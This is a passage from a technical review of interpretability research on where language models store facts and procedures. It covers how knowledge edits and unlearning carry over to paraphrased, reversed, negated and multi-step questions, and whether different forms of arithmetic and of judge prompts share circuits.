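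The circuit found for a task also depended on the scoring method. When Li and Subramani scored the components with two methods, the two circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, less than the overlap between circuits for different tasks under one of the methods.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found much less sharing. They compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half the tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and half tested its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The circuits for form overlapped little with the circuits for use, and little with each other. But the circuits for form could perform each other's tasks better than the tasks that tested use.

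Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits made of connections. Two circuits can contain mostly the same components but connect them differently, as Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2. Overlap is therefore a poor measure of whether two tasks share a mechanism unless researchers also test whether one circuit can perform the other's task.

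The shared layers are a reason for caution about editing. A feed-forward layer may carry the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle and be necessary for the answer, but it may be just as necessary for addition and logic. Results for whole layers give very little evidence about where in a layer a fact might be, or whether the layer contributes anything specific to that fact.

### Which sense of "stored" each method supports

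A model can store something in the sense that researchers can decode it from activations, that a behaviour needs a certain component, or that changing certain weights changes the behaviour. The methods support different senses:

| Method | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or logit lens | Researchers can decode the information | Whether the model uses it |
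| Tracing or patching a whole activation | The activation also carries enough information to affect the answer | Which weights supplied it |
| Patching a trained direction | The same, provided the whole activation has a similar effect | Whether the model normally uses that direction |
| Ablation | The behaviour needs the component | What the component contributes, and to how many other tasks |
| Circuit search | The circuit is enough to keep most of the performance | Whether it is one mechanism or several |
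| Weight edit | Changing the weights changes the behaviour | Whether those weights held the original fact |

None of these results alone shows that particular weights contain a fact. The experiments by Nief and colleagues came closer, because transplanting newly trained weights directly tests where a fact was stored during training. This test is much harder to do for facts like the location of the Space Needle, which a model learns along with everything else in its original training.

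The same limits apply to procedures. Suppose a model fails on "forty-four plus twenty-two" but answers 66 when researchers copy in an activation from its run on "44 + 22 =". The activation may have started a method of addition that the worded prompt did not trigger, or it may have delivered a sum that the model had already calculated from the digits. Researchers can tell these apart by copying the activation from a different sum, such as 31 + 15. If the model still answers 66, the activation supplied the method, and if it answers 46, the activation supplied the result.

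## Whether an edit made in one wording holds in others

A changed answer is poor evidence that the edited weights stored the fact. How far the change spreads to other answers is more informative. If a model stores a fact in one place and retrieves it from there for every question, replacing the fact should change every answer that depends on it.

Suppose a researcher moves the Eiffel Tower to London, using only the first wording below:

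| Form | Question | Answer if the edit carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Edited wording | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | London |
| Paraphrase | Where would a tourist find the Eiffel Tower? | London |
| Reversal | Does London contain the Eiffel Tower? | Yes |
| Two steps | What is the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The pound |
| Multiple choice | Is the Eiffel Tower in (A) Paris or (B) London? | B |
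| True/false | True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in London. | True |

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, paired 4,000 edits with questions about facts up to two steps away from the edited one. They counted only edits that had worked on a direct question, and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. In models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, ROME, MEMIT and MEND (which trains a second network to make the edits) still averaged 38–66% accuracy across six kinds of question. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights.

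### Paraphrases

Early editing results looked nearly perfect, partly because the tests helped the model. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom Grete Stern married. If the model began with the wrong name, the usual test supplied "Horacio" and gave credit for continuing with "Coppola". The test also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid any later errors.

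In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had originally got wrong. They then let the models write freely and had another language model mark the answers. Under this more realistic test, average success fell from 96% to 39% on the edited wording and from 78% to 35% on paraphrases. The edits did almost as badly on the edited wording as on paraphrases, so most of the failures were not due to the change of wording.

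The drop in success from paraphrasing also varied with the facts being edited. For ROME in Llama-3-8B, success fell from 82% to 79% on one dataset, from 69% to 57% on another and from 88% to 49% on a third.

Edits usually held when the subject was called by another name. Cohen and colleagues edited facts about subjects such as Prince, then asked about the same subjects under aliases such as Prince Roger Nelson. Accuracy was at least 87% in every setting. A description that shares no words with the original name would probably be a harder test.

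### The reversed question

London has many landmarks, so a reversed question about the tower has to be a yes/no question. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested relations like this, where many subjects share an answer, in Llama-3-8B. They used AlphaEdit, an editing method that limits damage to other stored outputs. The edited model gave the new answer to 99% of direct questions and 88% of paraphrases, but answered only 41% of reversed yes/no questions correctly.

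Open questions were much harder. After an edit that makes Paris the capital of England, the model should answer "Paris" when asked for England's capital. On relations like this, the model gave the new answer to 98% of direct questions but only 0.9% of reversed ones. Most methods left the probability of the desired answer unchanged or lowered it.

An addressable memory would produce this pattern, because the yes/no question still names the edited subject and the open question does not. The old answer also belongs to a separate fact, that London is the capital of England, which the edit did not change. So failed reversals show that an edit works in only one direction, but they are not evidence that the model had two copies of the edited fact.

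The model can draw the reverse conclusion when the new fact is in the prompt. With some worked examples there too, it answered 52% of the reversed open questions correctly.

Changing the order in which a model predicts words may not fix this. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that can fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence. Such a model can in principle predict either end of a fact from the other, but an update fitted to one key can still fail to activate when the question is reversed. The proposed remedy is to install keys from both ends of the statement.

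### Questions with two steps

To name the currency used at the relocated tower, a model has to combine the edited fact with one it already knew. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits led to the right answer on about 38% of the two-step questions used by Cohen and colleagues, whether the edited fact came first or second. When it comes second, the question may not name the edited subject. For example, after an edit to Prince's siblings, a question might ask for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. Correct answers to such questions are hard to explain if the edit only linked a name in the prompt to a new word.

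Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failed answers from each of three models edited with ROME. Only 20.5–27% of them gave the old answer. In the rest, the model declined to answer or gave an unrelated or incorrect answer. The benchmark includes questions whose answers should not have changed, so this count may understate how often the old fact survived. It still suggests that many edits disturbed the model's knowledge.

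A model can give the right answer without working through both steps. *ACE* (2025) tests for this by masking the last part of an edit. The model still represented the intermediate entity but lost the final answer, which the paper takes as proof that the new fact passes through the intermediate step. However, an edit that inserted the final answer directly would give the same result, because masking it would not affect activations earlier in the model. Changing the intermediate entity would be a better test. If replacing the internal representation of the United Kingdom with that of Japan changes the answer from "pound" to "yen", the model is using that step.

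### True/false questions and negation

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied up to 2,000 edits per dataset with each of nine methods. One edit, for example, changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. After editing with MEMIT, one of the nine methods, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer to 93.4% of the edited prompts in one dataset, but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements to be true.

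The separate encodings that Elhelo and colleagues describe would predict this result. A simpler possible explanation is that editing the model to make "English" more likely after the name Darrieux does not make "true" more likely.

The researchers tested that possibility with negated sentences. After the same kind of edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and similar prompts with the new answer 69% of the time. This may partly reflect a general weakness with negation, since an unedited model might also answer "French". The result of a second test is harder to explain that way. When the edit itself stated that the mother tongue was *not* English, the model still gave the new answer to the positive question 82% of the time.

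In both cases, the edit seems to have linked a word to a name largely regardless of the words between them. This can easily happen with MEMIT because it edits at the subject's last token, before the model has read "is" or "is not". But on another dataset, the new answer followed a negated question only 6% of the time, compared with 78% for the positive one.

### Written reasoning

Written reasoning could help an edit apply more widely, because the model can restate the new fact and work from its own text. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports such a benefit for facts updated in a separate memory of embeddings, where intermediate reasoning steps can activate the updated entries. The benefit extended to questions with four steps.

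But each sentence the model writes is also another place where the old fact can reappear. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. AlphaEdit edits, made one at a time, succeeded on 43% of direct questions, 24% of paraphrases and 9% of questions about implied facts. ROME did slightly worse on direct questions (36%) but better on paraphrases (42%) and implied facts (18%). A method that retrieves the new fact and puts it in the prompt succeeded on 85% of direct questions, 84% of paraphrases and 42% of questions about implied facts.

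Ren and colleagues describe cases in which the edited model produced the right next word but then returned to the outdated fact as it reasoned. They don't report how often this happened. *CRANE* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, points out that standard tests would miss such failures because they don't check the reasoning.

### Removing a fact

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge without putting anything in its place. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tried to remove what Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew about 200 famous people. Three of the methods they compared work in very different ways:

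- Refusal tuning trains the model to answer questions about a person with "I don't know" or similar.
- Gradient ascent trains the model to assign a lower probability to text about the person.
- Concept redirection, their own method, edits a feed-forward layer so that, for example, the model treats Stephen King as Donald Trump.

The table shows how far each method reduced the probability of the right answer, relative to its original value:

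| Form of question | Refusal tuning | Gradient ascent | Concept redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 58.1% | 42.5% | 71.5% |
| Fill in the blank | 34.0% | 49.0% | 59.6% |
| Multiple choice | 5.7% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Answer spelled out letter by letter | 19.2% | 14.6% | 28.7% |
| Open question about unrelated knowledge | 48.1% | 8.4% | 3.5% |

Refusal tuning lowered the probability of right answers almost as much for unrelated open questions as for questions about the targeted people. The model had apparently learned to refuse a type of question more than it had forgotten any facts. Gradient ascent made particular words less likely, and it worked less well when the answer was a letter such as "B" or when the model had to spell the answer out.

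On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the right choice fell from 71% to 67% after refusal tuning and to 54% after concept redirection. These figures understate how much knowledge was removed, because a model without it would still sometimes choose correctly by chance. Changing how the model recognises a person therefore carried over to more forms of question than training it to refuse did, but the knowledge still influenced answers to some forms.

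Traces of a removed fact can also remain inside the model. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in which supposedly forgotten answers came back. Some late attention heads still promoted the old answer. Suppressing the directions in those heads that contributed most to the old answer reduced its probability from 54% to 29%.

### Editing a procedure

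To edit a procedure, a researcher would have to change the model's answers to inputs that weren't used in the edit. Making a model answer 67 to "44 + 22 =" only changes one sum. If the new rule is "add the numbers, then add one", the model should also answer 47 to "31 + 15 =", including when the sum is written in words or in code. A new coding convention would have to appear in programs the model had not seen, and a new pattern of reasoning in arguments on other subjects.

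The nearest experiments edit judgements and definitions rather than procedures. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) corrected GPT-2's judgements of whether statements such as "Furnishings make noise" are plausible. Using causal tracing, they found no clear location for these judgements until they had trained the models on the task. Editing at the subject, as MEMIT does for facts, worked poorly. Plausibility depends on every part of the sentence, so they also tried editing at the verb and the object. The F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, was about 11 points higher with the adapted method than with further training.

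They also checked whether an edited model accepted reasons for the corrected judgement, such as "Inanimate objects cannot make noise". This tests whether one judgement agrees with a general rule. To test an edit to the rule itself, they would have had to change the general statement and then check whether the model's judgements about rocks, tables and other objects changed too.

Xu and colleagues edited definitions of concepts, which apply to many cases. After an edit with ROME, Llama-2-13B gave the new definition 99.8% of the time, and for 74% of paraphrases, but judged only 38% of the reversed statements correctly. None of these questions tested whether the model applied the definition to new examples.

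A procedure also has no single subject to which an edit could be keyed. If addition uses a shared circuit, changing that circuit could alter every sum, but if it uses many narrow rules, an edit would have to change them consistently. Even with a shared circuit, one ROME edit would probably not be enough, because it can only add multiples of one vector, and steps forward on a number dial point in different directions from different positions.

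### Another copy or a forced answer

When an edit fails after the wording changes, the model may have had another copy of the fact, or the edit may only have forced a new output for certain inputs. If another copy remains, the model should give the old answer, "Paris". If the edit only forced an output, the new answer, "London", should also appear where it doesn't belong, and the edit should have little effect when the right answer is a different word, such as "true".

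The results on negation and refusal tuning support forced outputs as the explanation, at least for those methods and datasets. Old answers also made up only a small share of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, which is evidence against surviving copies as the main explanation. But an edit that forces an output can leave the original fact in place, so if "Paris" returned, that would not show that the model had stored it twice.

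Xie and colleagues found the most direct evidence that the old answer survives an edit. They chose edits that seemed successful but failed when text mentioning the old answer came before the question. In these cases, switching off certain attention heads in late layers lowered the probability of the old answer by 16–25 percentage points and raised that of the new one by 3–14 points. The heads might have been retrieving the old answer from the weights or copying it from the added text.

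To separate the two explanations, researchers need to test the model before editing it. They could find the components it needs to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", switch them off, and ask the true/false question. They would also ask true/false questions about other facts, to check that the model can still answer questions of that kind. If it still answers correctly about the tower, that answer does not depend on those components, which suggests that the model stores another copy of the fact elsewhere. If it no longer does, both wordings depend on the same components. In that case, if an edit to those components changes the completed sentence but not the true/false answer, the edit has forced an output for one wording without replacing the fact that both wordings use.

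## Whether different forms of one problem use the same circuit

An edit may fail because of how it was done rather than how the model works. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by leaving the weights alone and comparing the components that a model uses for each form of a problem. Two studies from 2026 did so for arithmetic, and their conclusions seem to conflict. De Varda and colleagues found that sums in digits and the same sums in words depend mostly on different neurons. Naganna and colleagues found a small set of neurons used for bare symbols, Python code and word problems, and concluded that arithmetic in Llama models depends little on form.

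### Sums in digits and in number words

De Varda and colleagues wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each using two or three numbers with two or three digits. They wrote every problem in digits and in English ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish and Italian words. They tested 13 base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Base models have had no further training to follow instructions. Each model saw one worked example in the same form as the problem and had to answer immediately.

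For each form, they took the top 1% of feed-forward neurons at the last token as the circuit and measured its Jaccard overlap with the same model's circuit for digits:

| Form | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digits circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The models also did better on the forms with more overlap. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digits circuit tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though with only 13 models the Italian figure could easily be due to chance. Better models might also differ from worse ones in many other ways, so comparing problems within one model is more informative.

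For these, the researchers calculated how heavily each problem in words relied on the neurons of the digits circuit:

loading = Σᵢ (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) · ∂M/∂aᵢ

The sum covers only the neurons in the digits circuit. Here x is the problem, x′ is the same problem with its plus and minus signs swapped, and aᵢ is a neuron's activation. M measures how much the model prefers its answer to x over its answer to x′, scaled to 0 for x′ and 1 for x. The loading therefore estimates how much of that preference runs through the digits circuit.

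Among problems written in words, those a model solved had higher loadings than those it failed. The difference was statistically significant in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low. Models were more likely to be right when it was high, but still often failed. So using the digits circuit seems nearly necessary for a right answer, but not sufficient.

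The link between loading and accuracy is moderate. The median correlation in English was 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in whether an answer was right. In Llama-3.1-8B, loading predicted accuracy about as well as the model's uncertainty over its next token did in English, but less well in Spanish and Italian. In all three languages, loading still added information beyond that uncertainty.

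Loading relies on attribution patching, which can be badly wrong, so de Varda and colleagues repeated the test with exact patches. They ran the sign-swapped problem and copied in the digits circuit's activations from the original problem in the same language. The patch restored more of the model's preference on problems the model had solved than on problems it had not. This held in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and the link between restoration and solving was much stronger than for randomly chosen neurons.

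The digits circuit might predict success only because it comes from a form in which models usually succeed. To check, the researchers used the same mix of 1,600 right and 400 wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each form. A circuit found in any of the four forms predicted accuracy in every other form, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. They take this as a sign that all the forms use one arithmetic circuit to different degrees. A circuit built from only the 400 wrong answers from the digits form predicted almost nothing, although the smaller sample may also have made it noisier.

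### How much sharing the overlap represents

A Jaccard overlap of 0.145 sounds smaller than it is. If two circuits have n neurons each and share m of them, their overlap is J = m/(2n − m). Rearranging gives the share of each circuit that also belongs to the other:

m/n = 2J/(1 + J)

For English, this is 0.29/1.145, or about 25%. It is about 14% for Spanish and 13% for Italian, compared with 1% for two random selections of the same size.

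A quarter is therefore far above chance, and it should be compared with an upper limit below 100%, because even two circuits found for the same form of a task can differ. Rai and colleagues found circuits twice for the same form, using separate halves of the data, and the two had an overlap of 0.58, which means they shared about 73% of their connections. This figure does not apply directly here, because their circuits consist of the top 5% of connections rather than the top 1% of neurons. De Varda's team reports no comparable limit for its own circuits.

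The English circuit also averages over all the problems, most of which the models got wrong. The overlap of 0.145 therefore reflects both the difference between digits and words and the difference between success and failure. The measure gives the lowest-ranked neuron in a circuit as much weight as the highest-ranked one, so two circuits could share their most important neurons and still have a low overlap.

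Addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how misleading a low overlap can be. Rai and colleagues found one circuit for prompts like "10 + 50 =" and another for questions like "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:". The overlap was 0.35, so each circuit shared about half of its connections with the other. They then tested the faithfulness of each circuit on both forms:

| Circuit found with | Faithfulness on symbols | Faithfulness on questions |
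|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Questions | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Either circuit can perform almost all of the other's function. However, the questions still used digits, and the model solved more than 97% of the problems in both forms. This change in form is easier than replacing 44 with "forty-four".

### Symbols, Python code and word problems

Naganna and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. Accuracy varied between forms here too, most clearly for multiplication:

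| Model | Bare symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Code was the easiest form for all three models, but bare symbols were harder than word problems for the smallest model and easier for the other two. If words simply activated a circuit built for symbols less reliably than symbols do, symbols should have been easier than word problems for all three models.

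They looked for neurons of the kind described by Nikankin and colleagues, which respond to a numerical pattern and promote matching answers. They ranked the neurons separately for each form, using only problems the model had solved, and kept those that ranked highly in all three. Then they tested these shared neurons in two ways:

- They set all the other neurons in the late feed-forward layers to their average activations. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, about 100–500 shared neurons per layer, or 0.7–3.5% of the layer, were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's performance.
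- They set only the shared neurons to their averages. Performance fell rapidly in every form, while doing the same to equally many random neurons had little effect.

The shared neurons also kept similar roles. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 54% of them matched exactly the same types of rule in all three forms, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For the other operations, 20–25% matched exactly. Partial agreement was higher, though for multiplication much of it would be expected by chance. The average overlap between a neuron's labels in two forms was 0.76, compared with 0.57 for shuffled labels.

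Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model failed in bare symbols but solved as code or as a word problem, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90% of the failures, while activations from code gave less stable results, which became worse when the researchers copied more neurons. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

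### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Naganna and colleagues found their circuits using only problems the model answered correctly, whereas de Varda and colleagues included every problem for which their method gave a usable score. If the model uses the shared neurons when it succeeds and often doesn't when it fails, a study of successes will find much more sharing. De Varda and colleagues' results on loading fit this explanation. Token position cannot explain the difference, because both studies examined neurons at the last token of the prompt.

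The two studies also change the form of a problem in different ways. In the Llama study, every number stays a single token, so a change of form alters the text around 44 but not 44 itself. In the other study's "forty-four plus twenty-two", the model has to assemble each number from several tokens before it can add. The models' failures in the two studies may therefore have different causes. Difficulty in assembling numbers could explain many of the failures in English, Spanish and Italian, but it cannot explain why Llama-3-8B multiplies better in code than in symbols.

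The studies also differ in which layers they cover. Naganna and colleagues looked only at late layers, where the model forms its answer. De Varda's circuits can include neurons from any layer, including ones that distinguish "+" from "−", or "plus" from "minus", before the model has an answer. Such neurons are more likely to vary with the wording.

The studies also measure different things. Overlap is the fraction of two circuits that is common to both, while the Llama experiments test whether the common part is enough to solve the problem. Even if two circuits share only a quarter of their parts, that quarter could be enough to solve nearly all the sums in both forms.

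The results are compatible with different forms sharing a late stage that some forms reach more reliably than others. To test this directly, researchers could measure how much the circuits for digits and number words overlap, using only problems that a model solves in both forms. They would also need to measure the overlap between circuits for two samples of digit problems, as an upper limit for the comparison.

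### What the transplanted activations carry

The repair by Naganna and colleagues might have restored the model's ability to calculate, or it might have copied in an answer that the model had already calculated from the other form. In Llama-3-8B, a linear probe could read the answer from the residual stream with more than 50% accuracy from layer 19 onwards, in all three forms. The repair copied activations in these late layers, where the right answer could already be present, so the second explanation is a serious possibility.

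The neurons' labels support the same conclusion. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 75–81% of the shared neurons' labels, depending on the problem's form, describe the result rather than the two numbers being added. When the model correctly answers 44 + 22, many of these neurons would represent facts such as "the result ends in 6". Copying their activations into another run pushes that run toward answering 66.

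A neuron's outgoing weights are the same for every prompt, so a neuron that raises the score of "66" in code will usually raise it in bare symbols too. The repair could therefore work even if the model used different earlier components to add the numbers in each form. The comparison with random neurons shows that the effect depends on which neurons the researchers copy, but it doesn't show whether those neurons carry a method or an answer.

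Copying activations from a different sum, such as 31 + 15, could distinguish the two explanations, because the model would answer 46 only if the activations carried the result. Another test is to copy activations from 50 + 16, which has the same answer as 44 + 22. If these repaired the failed sum as well as activations from a matched problem, the original numbers would not matter. The reported recovery rates come from matched problems, so they are consistent with both explanations.

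The ablation results are stronger evidence of sharing, because they show that correct answers in all three forms depend on the same late neurons. But these neurons could all be part of a final step that turns a calculated result into a number token, and the calculations before that step could differ between forms. Naganna and colleagues attribute failures across forms mostly to the activation state of a shared circuit rather than to separate circuits. However, earlier components that differ between forms could cause the wrong activation state.

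The experiments used code and word problems to correct failures on problems written in bare symbols. They did not test whether digits could correct failures on number words, the change that would help with "forty-four plus twenty-two".

### Reading a problem and calculating the answer

Before adding numbers written as words, a model has to combine the tokens of each number, identify the operation, and bring the numbers and operation together. A failure at any of these steps can produce a wrong sum even if the addition circuit works correctly. For example, a model that reads "forty-four" as 40 and then correctly adds 22 will answer 62 instead of 66.

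*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested the ability to formulate a problem separately from the ability to calculate its answer. When Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models answered without written reasoning, calculation limited their accuracy much more than formulation did. Patching experiments suggested an "abstract-then-compute" process, in which a model first represents the relation between the quantities, such as one number plus another, and then calculates the result. The researchers could transfer these abstract representations between problems.

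If this process is general, models could handle a word problem and a bare sum differently at first but use the same later calculation for both. This would explain why the late neurons in the Llama study are used for several forms of a problem. Misreading would still not account for every failure, since Cheng and colleagues found that models could often set up the calculation for a word problem but not carry it out.

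In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied how numbers reach the place where a model calculates. They restricted when and where information could move between tokens, and found that models could do much of their mental arithmetic at the last token, in late layers, after receiving information from other positions in only a few middle layers. The attention heads that carry the operands are therefore a possible point of failure between reading and calculation.

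The two studies of arithmetic across forms do not settle whether different forms share this routing. Both scored feed-forward neurons at the last token, and Naganna and colleagues leave the attention heads to future work. If a wording prevents the heads from passing 44 to the late neurons, those neurons will receive the wrong input, and strengthening a general signal for addition will not supply the missing number.

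This separation also helps interpret de Varda's results. A low loading could mean that the numbers or the operation never reached the digits circuit in a usable form. A high loading with a wrong answer could mean that the circuit received the wrong numbers or miscalculated with the right ones. The answers would help distinguish these cases, since an answer such as 62 suggests that the model misread a number.

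### Variants of one task

Arithmetic might be unusually consistent, since every form of a sum must have the same answer. Rai and colleagues tested 32 variants of four tasks: addition, choosing between names, remembering which item is in which box, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants changed the wording, complexity or labels, but not the task. They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small and two models with 7–8 billion parameters.

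For each pair, they tried the circuit from one variant on the other. They counted a failure if it was less faithful than the second variant's own circuit by more than the variation expected from sampling:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Items in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
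| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Most pairs therefore share some components but are not interchangeable. In one task, a prompt lists eight items in eight boxes and asks what one box contains. On questions about the last item, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's circuit for the last item had a faithfulness of 0.93, but its circuit for the first item had a faithfulness of only 0.27. The last item's circuit did work on questions about the first item. That circuit may contain everything needed for both positions, or the two positions may use different mechanisms that partly overlap.

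In all three models, the circuit found for problems with names such as "Mary" failed on problems with labels such as "Person X", and vice versa. Each fell 8–27 percentage points short of the circuit found for the version being tested. A superficial change of labels can therefore alter which connections a model needs, even when the model solves both versions almost perfectly.

Addition was much more stable. The two pairs that transferred in only one direction narrowly missed the threshold, since no addition circuit tested on another variant scored more than about 3 points below that variant's own circuit. But this comparison tested only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and no variant had its numbers written as words.

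Overlap was again a weak predictor of whether circuits could replace each other. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed in both directions.

### Shared heads with different inputs

Components can also overlap while the information passing between them differs. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt by asking why each attention head attended to a particular token. Ignoring position encodings and constant terms, a head's attention score from position d to position s is

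A′ = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

The vectors x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side splits Ω into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each pair with a strength σₖ. The residual stream is a sum of outputs from earlier components, so the researchers could calculate how much each component contributed along each direction. They removed the most important contributions one at a time until the head's attention fell below a threshold. The removed contributions form the signals in the circuit.

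Researchers compared prompts that make a model choose between two names. GPT-2's circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, smaller changes in wording mattered more, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". The same kind of rewording can therefore affect one model's circuit much more than another's.

In GPT-2, one attention head helped to copy the right name whether it came first or second in a pair, but the head received very different signals in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name, Kelly, comes second, and the signal reaching the head was automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name came first, the head relied on more general signals about repeated sentence structure. A language model wrote and checked these descriptions, so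 they are only suggestive, but the difference between the signals does not depend on them.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model used many of the same components for each language, but partly different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although this comparison covers only six language pairs.

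In arithmetic, then, a shared set of neurons could still receive different inputs for each form of a problem. Neurons that respond to "the result ends in 6" might do so for both a sum in symbols and a word problem, but different signals might activate them in each case. Ablation would show that both forms need these neurons, but changing one of the earlier signals could affect only one form. These experiments used much smaller models than most of the arithmetic research, so they show that this arrangement is possible, not that it is usual in larger models.

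### One judgement in two question formats

Changing the question format tests a different kind of sharing, since the model has to express the same information differently. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied language models that rate text. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

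The researchers traced one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for labels such as "Yes" and "No". They called the shared part the "latent evaluator" and the format-specific parts "task formatters". In Gemma-3-12B, for judgements of grammatical acceptability, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the label circuit.

Paraphrasing the instructions changed these circuits little. The circuits for two wordings overlapped about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data. Only renaming the prompt's field labels noticeably reduced the overlap. Changing the question format affected the late components more than rephrasing the request did.

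To test whether the common part carries a judgement, Feldhus and colleagues copied its activations from a prompt that deserved five stars into a classification prompt that should receive a negative answer. If the rating and the label depend on the same judgement, the negative answer should become positive. The table gives the share of answers that did:

| Judgement | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
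|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 100% | 91.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Logical relation | 99.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Sentence similarity | 100% | 5.1% | – | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Restaurant and business reviews | 66.4% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Preference between answers | 100% | 41.2% | 22.2% | 7.7% | 5.3% |

Some of these figures are based on 26 or fewer prompt pairs, including all three for acceptability in the Qwen and Llama models and three of the five for preferences. Even so, the results range from almost complete transfer to none. When the transfer worked, the model gave a positive label such as "Yes", never the number 5, so the activations carried something more general than the rating prompt's output token.

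The researchers attribute the failures to the formatters. They argue that the common part produces a stable judgement, but these later components sometimes cannot turn it into the requested label. Smaller interventions along a single direction support this explanation, because they still moved the ratings in many cases where copying the whole pattern had failed to change a label. But in some models the pattern itself may also be specific to ratings, which would prevent a classification prompt from using it.

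It is also unclear how much the common part has to do with judging. In four of the five models, it consisted mostly or entirely of whole feed-forward layers, which can contain neurons for many unrelated tasks. Switching it off destroyed the models' judgements and, in those four models, usually damaged factual knowledge less than switching off random components did. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, accuracy on questions about clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48%. Switching off random components reduced it further, to about 20%, but those components could include layers that nearly every task needs.

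## Whether a failed wording means missing or unreached knowledge

A model that fails on "forty-four plus twenty-two" may lack a method for the sum, or it may have one and fail to use it. Similarly, a model that gets a fact wrong may not have stored it, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares the missing fact to an empty shelf and the unretrieved one to a lost key.

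To test the two explanations, researchers need definitions that an experiment can check:

- Knowledge is unreached if a model fails with one prompt, but another prompt or an intervention makes it succeed more often than guessing would, without supplying the answer or teaching the method.
- Knowledge is missing if no such prompt or intervention exists.

If a model fails with one wording, a well-controlled success with another can show that it had the knowledge and the first wording didn't reach it. Repeated failures can't prove that the knowledge is missing, however many there are, because the next prompt might work.

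### How a success can mislead

Researchers rely on four main kinds of success, and each can occur without the knowledge:

| Success | How it can mislead | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| In another form | The new form contains clues or lists the answer | Remove the subject and see whether the model still answers |
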